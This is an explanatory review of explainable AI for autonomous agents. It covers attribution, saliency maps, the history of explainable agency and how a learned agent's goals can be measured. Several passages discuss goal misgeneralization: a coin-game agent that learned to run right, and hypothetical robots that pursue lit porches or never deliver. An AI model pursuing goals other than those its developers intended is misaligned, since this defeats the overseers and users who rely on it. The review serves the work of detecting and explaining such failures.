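# Explaining the goals and behaviour of autonomous agents, for control, improvement and trust

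## Agents, classifiers and two kinds of explanation

An autonomous agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some objective. Examples include warehouse robots, programs that play video games, and a program that uses a language model to read a bug report, edit the code and run the tests. People give agents work that takes many steps and rarely watch every step, so they are left asking what the agent is trying to do and why it took a particular action. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its recent methods were developed for a simpler kind of system, the classifier.

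A classifier takes one input and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories. Given a photograph, it might return "cat" with a probability of 0.93. That answer has no effect on the next photograph. Developers usually train a classifier on labelled examples, so they can compare each of its answers with the correct one.

An agent's developer often has no such list of correct answers, because nobody can say in advance what the right move is at every moment of a long game. In reinforcement learning, a widely used way of training agents by trial and error, the developer instead supplies a reward function, which gives the agent a numerical reward after each action. The agent learns to accumulate reward over time. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, $s_t$, and takes an action, $a_t$. The surroundings return a reward, $r_{t+1}$, and a next state, $s_{t+1}$, and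 the loop begins again. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and observations in one run.

Training favours policies that collect a large total, with later rewards counting for less. That total is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

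The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in a hall with enough battery for one more job. Cleaning up the crumbs beside it earns 2 points on the next move, while cleaning the kitchen floor earns 5 points on the fourth move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the kitchen is worth $0.9^3 \times 5$, about 3.6, so the better policy is to drive past the crumbs. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the kitchen is worth only about 0.6, so the better policy is to clean the hall. The robot's camera image at that moment would not show its owner why it ignored the crumbs.

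### Data-driven and goal-driven XAI

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) divides the field in two. Data-driven XAI explains an opaque machine-learning model's decision by the data that went into it. For the cat photograph, that might mean finding the parts of the image responsible for the label. A common form is feature attribution, which uses a score or heat map to show how much each part of the input influenced the output.

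Anjomshoae and colleagues use "goal-driven XAI" and "explainable agency" interchangeably for research that aims to build agents and robots able to explain their behaviour to a lay user. The explanations refer to the agent's goals, beliefs and plans.

Anjomshoae and colleagues start from psychology in arguing that explaining agents is a subject of its own. People understand one another by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, and they do the same with machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this habit the intentional stance. A user whose robot offers no explanation will therefore make one up, and it may have little to do with how the robot works. Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that this can spoil the interaction and in some cases endanger the user.

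*Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) adopts both definitions almost unchanged and adds a classification of agents. Deliberative agents plan with a symbolic model of the world. The best-known deliberative design is the BDI agent, whose programmers give it explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Reactive agents respond to what they sense, one action at a time, without a model of the world. The paper includes reinforcement learning agents in this group when they learn a policy directly, without learning such a model. Hybrid agents combine the deliberative and reactive approaches.

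In this literature, both BDI agents and policies trained by reward count as goal-driven, but the word "goal" covers two rather different situations. A BDI agent stores its goal in memory, so an explanation can simply report it. A policy trained by reward may not store a goal at all, so someone has to infer what it tends to bring about from its behaviour or from the inside of the network, and that inference can be wrong.

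The boundary with data-driven XAI is also blurrier than the definitions suggest. A heat map over the screen of a game-playing agent explains the agent's action, but it does so by citing input data. *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* draws the line partly by audience. It says that interpretable machine learning typically serves experts who want insight into a model, while explainable agency serves a broader group, including end users, and that researchers should ideally judge its explanations in studies with human subjects. A developer looking for a fault in a trained agent doesn't quite fit either description. It seems safest to base the two labels on what an explanation cites, either input data or goals and plans, and to leave open who reads it.

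### From rule traces to explainable agency

Explanation was already a concern in the 1970s, when expert systems reasoned with hand-written if-then rules. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) recounts that doctors would not take the diagnoses of programs such as MYCIN on faith, so developers made the programs show how they had reached them. The simplest way was to replay the chain of rules. According to *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994), these traces tended to fail because they included too much detail about the program and too little about the subject or the reasons for the program's design.

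Johnson's own system, Debrief, explained an agent that acted as a fighter pilot in battlefield simulations. Military users needed to check that the pilot behaved as a human would. Johnson pointed out that they could not easily check this by watching from outside, because the behaviour depended on how the agent assessed the situation and on goals that changed from moment to moment.

After a mission, the user picks a line from a summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and asks for the reason. Debrief restores the recorded situation, disconnects the decision-making program from the simulator and reruns it to confirm that it makes the same choice. It then removes features of the situation one at a time, rerunning the decision each time. If removing a feature changes the choice, Debrief includes that feature in the explanation. The weapons decision took seven of these reruns, two to establish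 that the approaching aircraft was relevant and five to find which facts about it were. These included that the aircraft was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief could also identify what the pilot might have done if the situation had been slightly different, which in this case was to fly closer to the aircraft.

This method is good where it can work, because the explanation comes from rerunning the actual decision process. That gives it a real claim to faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the behaviour. But the method needs features that already have names. Johnson's pilot stored "known hostile" as a separate item that Debrief could delete, and few neural networks have contents labelled this way.

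Ten years later van Lent and colleagues built an explanation facility into Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers who command an infantry company. Later writers credit them with coining the term "explainable AI". The player gives orders to platoons, and the game's software breaks each order into smaller tasks, down to tasks for individual soldiers. They had noticed that as such software grew more complex, players could feel that their orders made no difference, or could blame the software for their own mistakes. So the game logs thousands of events per mission, and in the review afterwards the player can click on a soldier and choose from a fixed menu of questions about his platoon. A platoon asked for its mission might report that it is clearing a building by first securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

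The system could not explain why the perimeter comes first, because the programmers had written the order of the steps into the task but not the reason for it. Van Lent and colleagues call this the system's fundamental limitation. They also mention that early versions answered questions about smaller units. The developers removed those answers partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. An Army evaluation in 2003 collected soldiers' opinions of the game but did not report on the explanation facility, so it provides no evidence that the answers helped anyone.

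The next large push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). By then the most successful systems learned their own internal representations and had no readable rules to replay. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their rationale, characterize their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). The programme set two kinds of problem. In one, a classifier picks items out of large amounts of images and video, and an intelligence analyst must decide which to pursue. In the other, an operator sends out an autonomous system trained by reinforcement learning, reviews its behaviour afterwards and decides which future tasks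 to delegate to it.

Of the eleven teams that built explainable systems, five worked only on classification, three only on autonomy and three on both. The slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI* (Gunning, 2017) list six questions that a user should be able to get answered, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?". The accompanying picture shows a classifier looking at a cat, with the explanation that it has fur, whiskers and claws. The list does not include a question about what the system is trying to achieve, which users would not ask about a cat classifier.

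In a two-page paper, *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) used the name "explainable agency" for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. One of their examples is a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal for another, and whose commander wants it to justify the change. They were interested in agents that receive instructions, work for a long time with little or no contact, and explain what they did afterwards. They thought this was far harder than explaining single choices as they arise. They listed four abilities that such an agent needs, from explaining its plans to speaking in terms that people find familiar, and knew of no system that had all four. Debrief and Full Spectrum Command came nearest, but neither dealt with plans that the agent had made itself.

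### What the researchers wanted explanations for

Anjomshoae and colleagues searched four databases for work on agents and robots that explain themselves. They found 303 papers and kept 62, all published in the decade to 2018. To qualify, a paper had to make an original contribution, such as a model or an implementation, and its agent had to communicate the explanation openly, whether through words, images or coloured lights. The number of papers rose from two in 2009 to eighteen in 2018, which the reviewers tentatively link to European data-protection law and the general attention to XAI.

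By 2018, researchers in this field had made a good case for why agents should explain themselves, but had shown rather little about whether the explanations helped. Many of the papers were conceptual, and 32% contained no evaluation. Another 59% reported a user study, though mostly with simple scenarios, and the remaining 9% used some algorithmic measure. Thirty-nine of the 62 papers drew on no theory from psychology or the social sciences about what makes an explanation work for people. The reviewers rated 40 papers good on motivation and only 12 good on results.

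The review also sorts the papers by their reasons for wanting explanations. A paper could give more than one.

| Motive | Papers | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 28 | Showing the user how the system works inside |
| Trust | 22 | Raising the user's trust in the system |
| Collaboration | 16 | Making a team of people and machines more efficient |
| Intent communication | 12 | Making the agent's goals and intentions understandable |
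| Control | 8 | Deciding how much autonomy to grant the agent |
| Education | 4 | Letting the user learn something from the system |
| Debugging | 3 | Notifying users of defects |

Transparency and trust are by far the most common motives. Both concern how the user regards the system, and an explanation could raise trust without the system deserving it. Motives that would change what an agent does, or what someone allows it to do, are among the least common, with eight papers for control and three for debugging. These figures count stated aims in a small sample that predates language-model agents, so they show where early effort went but not which purposes explanations serve well.

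A broader survey, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021), covers the neglected purposes more fully, though mostly for ordinary machine-learning models. Saeed and Omlin define explainability as giving insights to a particular audience to meet a particular need. They argue that developers need explanations to debug and improve a system and to prevent faulty behaviour. End users need them for trust, and to learn whether the system "serves what it is designed for instead of what it was trained for", a phrase that could also describe the whole problem with agents. Yet in their catalogue of open problems, drawn from 58 papers, the entry for explainable agency lists only one paper.

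### Four purposes

Explaining an agent's goals and behaviour has four uses, which matter to different people. Developers need explanations to avoid unintended behaviour, by finding out, preferably before release, whether the agent has learned to pursue something other than what they intended. They also need explanations to improve the agent, by working out what to change in the reward function, the training or the design to fix a known weakness. Overseers, who are responsible for the agent while it runs, need explanations for control, to decide how much it may do alone and when to step in or stop it. Users need them to judge how far to trust the agent in the situation at hand, since relying on it too much is as much a mistake as relying on it too little.

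## Why explaining an agent differs from explaining a classifier

Many researchers treat explaining an agent as a separate task from explaining a classifier. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) argue that explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), the study of how to explain agents trained by reward, should count as a distinct branch of XAI. Their argument starts from three premises.

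### The premises

An agent's action changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answer does not, so explaining one label requires only the input and the model. An agent's present state depends partly on its earlier actions, although a slipping wheel or another robot in the way may also have contributed. Dazeley and colleagues infer from this that a sequence of steps holds causal information that no single step has, and that an explanation can use it to connect an action to a long-term goal. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, make the point in statistical terms. Machine-learning methods commonly assume that examples are independent draws from one distribution, and an agent whose actions affect its later situations breaks that assumption.

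The agent is also assumed to learn from reward, which may arrive many actions later, rather than from correct answers. An odd-looking action could therefore be a mistake or the best move available. Dazeley and colleagues recall the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators and turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, reportedly did not know why the program had played the move until he examined its calculations.

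The remaining premise is that people around an agent do not automatically know its aim. Some agents work out sub-goals for themselves or switch between objectives. A robot might have to tidy a room quickly without breaking anything delicate, and a person who sees it stop beside a vase can't tell which objective made it stop. This is the weakest of the premises. Dazeley and colleagues concede that if an agent has a single preset goal that it cannot change, users often know the goal already or can pick it up by watching, and a developer can add it to the explanation. This assumes that the policy pursues the goal its developer set, which is not guaranteed, and some would question whether a learned policy has a goal at all.

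Dazeley and colleagues conclude that an explanation of an agent should cover a stretch of behaviour and its purpose. They call an explanation "zero-order" if it covers only the agent's immediate reaction to input, and "first-order" if it cites the agent's current goal. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language-model agents, which can search a codebase, plan a change, edit several files and run the result. They add that a small error early in a plan can spread to every later task that depends on it.

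### A robot that turns away from its destination

Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery is four steps from a customer's door. It earns 10 points on the move after it arrives, when it hands over the parcel. If it drives straight there, it has a 0.3 chance of arriving before the battery dies. If it goes by way of a charging station, the trip takes eight steps but it is certain to arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two options are worth:

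$$Q(\text{direct}) = 0.3 \times 0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 1.97$$

$$Q(\text{recharge}) = 0.9^8 \times 10 \approx 4.30$$

Here $Q$ is the action value, the expected discounted return if the robot takes that action and then follows its policy. Recharging has a value more than twice as high, so the robot turns away from the door.

A feature attribution for that action would correctly give the battery reading a high score. With a full battery, the direct route would be certain and worth 6.56, so the robot would have gone straight on. The attribution has some use, because an engineer who suspected a camera fault could look elsewhere.

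The customer watching from the window learns very little from the score. It does not include the charging station, the four extra steps or the robot's return, so she can't tell whether to wait or order another courier. Suppose a second robot's training went wrong, so that it keeps its battery full and never delivers anything. It turns away at the same moment, and its battery reading also gets a high score. The two robots differ in what they do after recharging, which an attribution for the turn does not cover.

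A goal-based explanation would be that the robot is going to recharge before delivering the parcel, because it would probably run out of power on the direct route. The robot's owner could also ask what would have changed its choice. The direct route is better when the chance of arriving exceeds $0.9^4$, about 66%. If she knows the battery gauge reads too low, she has grounds to override the robot.

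As with the vacuum cleaner, the choice also depends on the discount factor: below about 0.74, the robot would risk the direct route. The discount factor is not part of the robot's input, so scores for the robot's observations cannot show its effect.

### What heat maps showed about game-playing agents

Researchers ran into this problem when they applied saliency maps, the heat maps used for image classifiers, to agents that play Atari video games. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. They used the maps to study what strong agents attend to and whether those agents make decisions for the right reasons.

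*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims about agents, drawn from 11 papers, that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would have been hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

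Atrey and colleagues then trained their own agents on two games and altered the game state to test whether the maps changed as the explanations implied. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular explanation is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and the map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent was aiming at tunnels, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the wall sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's location, so it was poor evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

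In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was bright on the saliency map throughout, possibly because the agent used it as a guide to its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse by varying amounts, usually because it died early, while the score stayed about as bright as before. The map therefore correctly marked the score as important but gave almost no indication of how the agent used it. Enemies also seemed to get brighter as they approached the player, but over 1,000 frames their brightness correlated only weakly with their distance, in inconsistent directions, and moving them closer or farther away had no clear effect.

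Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can usefully suggest hypotheses but are poor at confirming them. They tested one training method on two games, so the details may not carry over to other agents. The problem isn't unique to agents, since other researchers had already criticized saliency maps for image classifiers. With agents, though, people were using maps of single frames to support claims about strategies that unfold over many frames.

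### A direct comparison on language-model agents

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to compare explanations for classifiers and agents by experiment. For the classifiers, they trained two models to sort online job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They explained the predictions with SHAP and LIME, two standard attribution methods, which scored how much each word pushed a prediction towards IT (as "software" did) or away from it (as "accounting" did). They then altered the data slightly and checked whether the words kept the same order of importance. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and 0.61 for a small neural network.

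The agent experiments used two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini used software tools to attempt 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. In AssistantBench, an agent based on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks that require finding information on the web. GPT-5 then read the execution trace, or log, of each run without being told whether the run had succeeded. It flagged violations of six rules on matters such as choosing suitable tools and keeping a consistent picture of the state of the task. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-5 flagged a violation of each rule.

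| Rule violated | TAU-bench, failed runs | TAU-bench, successful runs | AssistantBench, failed runs | AssistantBench, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions match the user's intent | 63% | 42% | 77% | 100% |
| Notices and recovers from errors | 68% | 68% | 52% | 50% |
| Tracks the state consistently | 53% | 19% | 45% | 50% |
| Uses tools correctly | 32% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Chooses suitable tools | 26% | 29% | 48% | 0% |
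| Keeps to its plan | 21% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

The main finding is that state-tracking errors were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. Chaduvula and colleagues interpret this as a gradual failure, in which the agent's representation of the booking diverges from the actual booking until the agent can no longer recover.

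This result holds only for TAU-bench. On AssistantBench the errors were slightly less common in failed runs, but only two runs succeeded, so the last column can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The TAU-bench percentages fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs, but the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28. If the percentages are right, the ratio of 2.7 is based on errors in ten failed runs and six successful ones, which is a small sample.

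The abstract claims that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably" to diagnosing failures in agents. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers never applied SHAP or LIME to the agents' actions. Instead, they reduced each TAU-bench run to six yes-or-no values, one per rule, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. SHAP ranked intent, state tracking and tool use as the most important rules. That ranking explains the regression, and it covers all the runs together, so it could not locate the mistake in any one of them.

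The comparison is unfair in other ways too. The 0.86 measures whether explanations stay the same when the data change slightly, not whether they are correct, and the paper has no equivalent figure for GPT-5's verdicts. It also doesn't check those verdicts against human judgement, though it acknowledges that using a model as judge introduces subjectivity. The researchers chose rules that describe ways for an agent to go wrong, so the rules would be expected to describe failures better than scores for words do. A verdict that the agent lost track of a booking identifies what went wrong but not why. A fairer test would plant a known fault in each run, apply both methods to the same runs and count how often each one finds the fault.

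### Attribution over earlier steps

Attribution does not have to stop at the agent's latest observation. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply it to everything that came before an action. They divide the history into pieces, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or the output of a tool, and reveal them one at a time to the language model behind the agent. After each piece they measure how likely the model is to produce the action that it eventually took. The score for piece $C_i$ is the change it makes to the log-probability of the action $a_T$:

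$$g_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

They then examine the highest-scoring pieces by removing one sentence at a time and by testing each sentence alone. One of their agents, a family financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal, recommended a $1,000 chair. An earlier message scored highest, in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and found that it saved money and brought in extra income. That message explains why the assistant changed its advice, and a heat map over the assistant's latest input would not have shown it.

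The evidence for the method is thin, because Qian and colleagues tested it on only eight runs they constructed themselves, all with one model. Another weakness is that when two pieces matter only in combination, the formula gives all the credit to the later one.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with more than 1,300 runs. A language model, with human review, labelled one earlier component of each run as the root cause of a particular action. The paper tests two methods, one that reveals the history piece by piece and one that removes a single component at a time, and performance varied substantially between settings. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies a similar idea to tools, rerunning an agent with different sets of tools to score how much each tool contributed to the agent's response.

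These methods can trace an action to a cause many steps back, which is often what a developer wants, so they weaken the claim that attribution is not useful for agents. But they don't show the action's purpose. The financial assistant might have come to treat expensive purchases as good investments, or it might have been trying to please a user who likes expensive things. The laptop message would score highly in both cases, but the advice the assistant gave the next customer would depend on which goal it had.

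### Is a policy just a classifier?

One could object that a policy is already a classifier, with the state as its input and the action as its label. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that many XRL methods treat it that way, including some that train a decision tree to copy a neural network's choices. Dazeley and colleagues accept that an agent's perception at any single moment works essentially like a supervised model's.

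The objection is right about single steps, but even a perfect account of every step can leave out the reasons for them. Suppose a decision tree reproduced the delivery robot's policy exactly, and one branch sent the robot to the charger whenever its charge fell below 20%. The robot's owner could predict every move and still not know why the threshold was 20% rather than 10%. The labels of past examples explain a classifier's threshold, but explaining the robot's requires looking at what happens after it heads for the charger. Milani and colleagues similarly note that explanations of single actions do not convey sub-tasks or plans.

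Some agents resemble classifiers more than others. For an agent trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, the right answer at each step is whatever the demonstrator did. But unlike a classifier's outputs, the agent's actions change what it sees next.

Classifiers are also used in processes that unfold over time. When a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, the bank never finds out whether that person would have repaid, and the next version of the model learns only from the people the bank accepted. Chaduvula and colleagues count a system as static if people evaluate it one prediction at a time, whatever goes on inside it, so the loan model may or may not count as static, depending on what someone wants to know about it. But its developers trained it to predict repayment, and nothing in that training rewarded it for changing who applies next year. Training by reward favours a policy because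 of its later effects. It therefore makes sense to ask what the robot's detour is for, whereas any purpose in rejecting a loan application is the bank's and not the model's.

The last objection is that attribution can take the future into account when applied to an agent's expected return. Several papers do this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a total among contributors by giving each one the average of what it adds over every order in which they could join. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) warns that applying the method to an agent's value estimates explains those estimates as predictions, but not the agent's performance.

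The delivery robot's expected return is 6.56 when it starts a trip with a full battery and 4.30 when it starts with a low one. If each happens on half its trips, the average is 5.43, so a low reading lowers the predicted return by about 1.1. If the robot could not see the reading and turned towards the charger on a random half of its trips, its expected return with a low battery would be only 3.14. Seeing the reading raises that to 4.30, a gain of about 1.2. The same reading therefore gets a negative score for its effect on the prediction and a positive one for its effect on performance.

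Two later papers, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), avoid this confusion by explaining an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions separately. This answers much of the complaint that attribution ignores the future. But the explanation is still a list of scores for features of the current state, so the customer at the window would still not learn that the robot is coming back.

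### Kind and degree

Much of the difference between agents and classifiers is a matter of degree. If the discount factor is 0 and actions have no effect on the next state, an agent only has to pick the best response to each input, which is close to classification. As actions have longer-lasting effects and later rewards count for more, more of the reason for each action lies outside the current input. Attribution can capture some of this by covering earlier steps or expected returns. Developers who want to know whether a robot's camera picked up a kerb can use the same tools as for a photo classifier.

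The difference in kind is narrower and concerns purpose. An agent trained by reward has learned to act for the sake of later results, so explaining it also involves identifying which results its behaviour tends to bring about. Scores for how much each input influenced one action cannot identify those results, because agents with different aims can react to the same input in the same way. Telling the two delivery robots apart requires finding out what they do after they recharge, by watching them, testing them in other situations or examining how they represent what comes next.

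## What the goal of a learned agent is

An explanation such as "the robot is going to recharge before delivering the parcel" assumes that the robot has a goal. When an agent is trained by reward, people use the word "goal" for four things, and all four can differ in the same agent.

### Four meanings of "goal"

Suppose a delivery company trains a robot in a simulated town. The intended goal is for each parcel to reach the customer who ordered it. The reward function gives 10 points when the robot opens its parcel hatch at the right address, so the robot earns as much for leaving a parcel on an empty doorstep as for handing it to the customer.

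In the simulator, the customer's house was always the one with its porch light on. If the customer's light is off and a neighbour's is on, the robot takes the parcel to the neighbour. Its learned goal is therefore to bring parcels to lit porches.

Engineers who examine the network find that the part estimating future reward gives its highest value to yet another target, the far end of the street, whichever lights are on. This location is the closest thing to a goal that the network represents, but the robot does not use it to steer.

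Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a real agent, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run to the right and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. The part of its network that estimates reward learned to assign value to a location. They call the training reward the "intended objective" and the reward that the agent appears to optimize the "behavioral objective". These terms leave no separate name for what the designer wants, which does little harm in a coin game but would hide the problem of the wet parcel.

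### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance is also a theory of when we are justified in treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the theory as allowing us to ascribe a goal to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. In principle, someone could predict the delivery robot's next turn by calculating every step in its network. Assuming that the robot wants to reach a lit porch gives the same answer much faster, and on Dennett's account that is enough to justify ascribing that goal to it.

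This account does not require anything inside the robot to correspond to a lit porch. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, note that it also allows several interpretations to be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They contrast this with a tradition in the philosophy of action, associated with Donald Davidson, in which a reason is an internal state that causes the action. The disagreement matters for explanation because a person who asks why the robot turned left may want to know what caused the turn, not just how to predict it.

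### Measuring goals from behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They write a candidate goal as a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes, then measure how well they can predict the agent's actions by assuming it pursues $U$.

An agent can pursue a goal without being very good at it, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the policy is:

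$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s])}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, this policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. For a series of decisions, the formula replaces the immediate utility with a value that also counts later steps. The measure uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the agent's real policy $\pi$, and compares that prediction with guessing at random among the $|A|$ available actions:

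$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. The average for random guessing is −0.69, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random has a MEG of 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable as that of a mouse that always goes to it.

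When nobody knows what the agent might be pursuing, the method searches a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They scored the best policy for each of several reward functions, widening the rewarded region from one square to four. The score for the true reward function fell as the region grew, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward function.

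The result also depends on which outcomes the investigator measures. If nobody records porch lights, the method cannot identify them as the delivery robot's goal. Also, any policy that always takes the same action in the same state gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text.

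The score also covers only the situations the agent encounters. In the simulated town, the house with the lit porch was always the one at the right address, so the goals of reaching the lit porch and reaching the right address would predict the robot's behaviour equally well.

### A language model in a grid world

Researchers who take a mechanistic approach look inside the agent for a representation of the goal that causes its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined such a search with behavioural tests. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly released OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned briefly before each move up, down, left or right.

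On the smallest grids, 7 squares across, 97% of the agent's moves were optimal. This fell to 79% on grids 15 squares across, and to 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent therefore seemed to respond to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

In tests with keys, the agent was sometimes drawn to keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally good routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It then reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest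 that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. "It is trying to reach the goal square" explains most of the agent's moves well, but doesn't account for its attraction to keys.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, from just before and just after its reasoning. A probe is a small model trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations.

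| What the probes read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square on the map | about 75% correct | about 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal, average error | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

The decoded maps tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, and they placed walls poorly. Even so, the probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, including on the largest grids. Another probe decoded the next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, this probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs. Random guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time, but that is a low bar because routes often continue in the same direction. After the model reasoned, the next move was easier to decode but longer plans were harder. Arghal and colleagues think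 reasoning may shift the model's representations away from the surroundings and towards the next action.

They also asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its blurry map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many failures came from poor information rather than a lack of direction. This is suggestive, but two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would match almost any altered map by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid (87%) better than the decoded one (82.5%). The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as correct.

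A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the replaced activations controlled the choice, the move should have changed to suit the other grid. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once always did, but such a broad change does not show where the relevant information is or what form it takes. The researchers therefore leave open whether the model uses the information that the probe found.

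Another limitation of these probes is that the prompt contained the position of the goal square, so a model might represent that position just from processing the prompt. A probe for the position finds something like a belief about where the square is, but does not show that the model is trying to get there.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Its best-known difficulty is that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity that they cannot.

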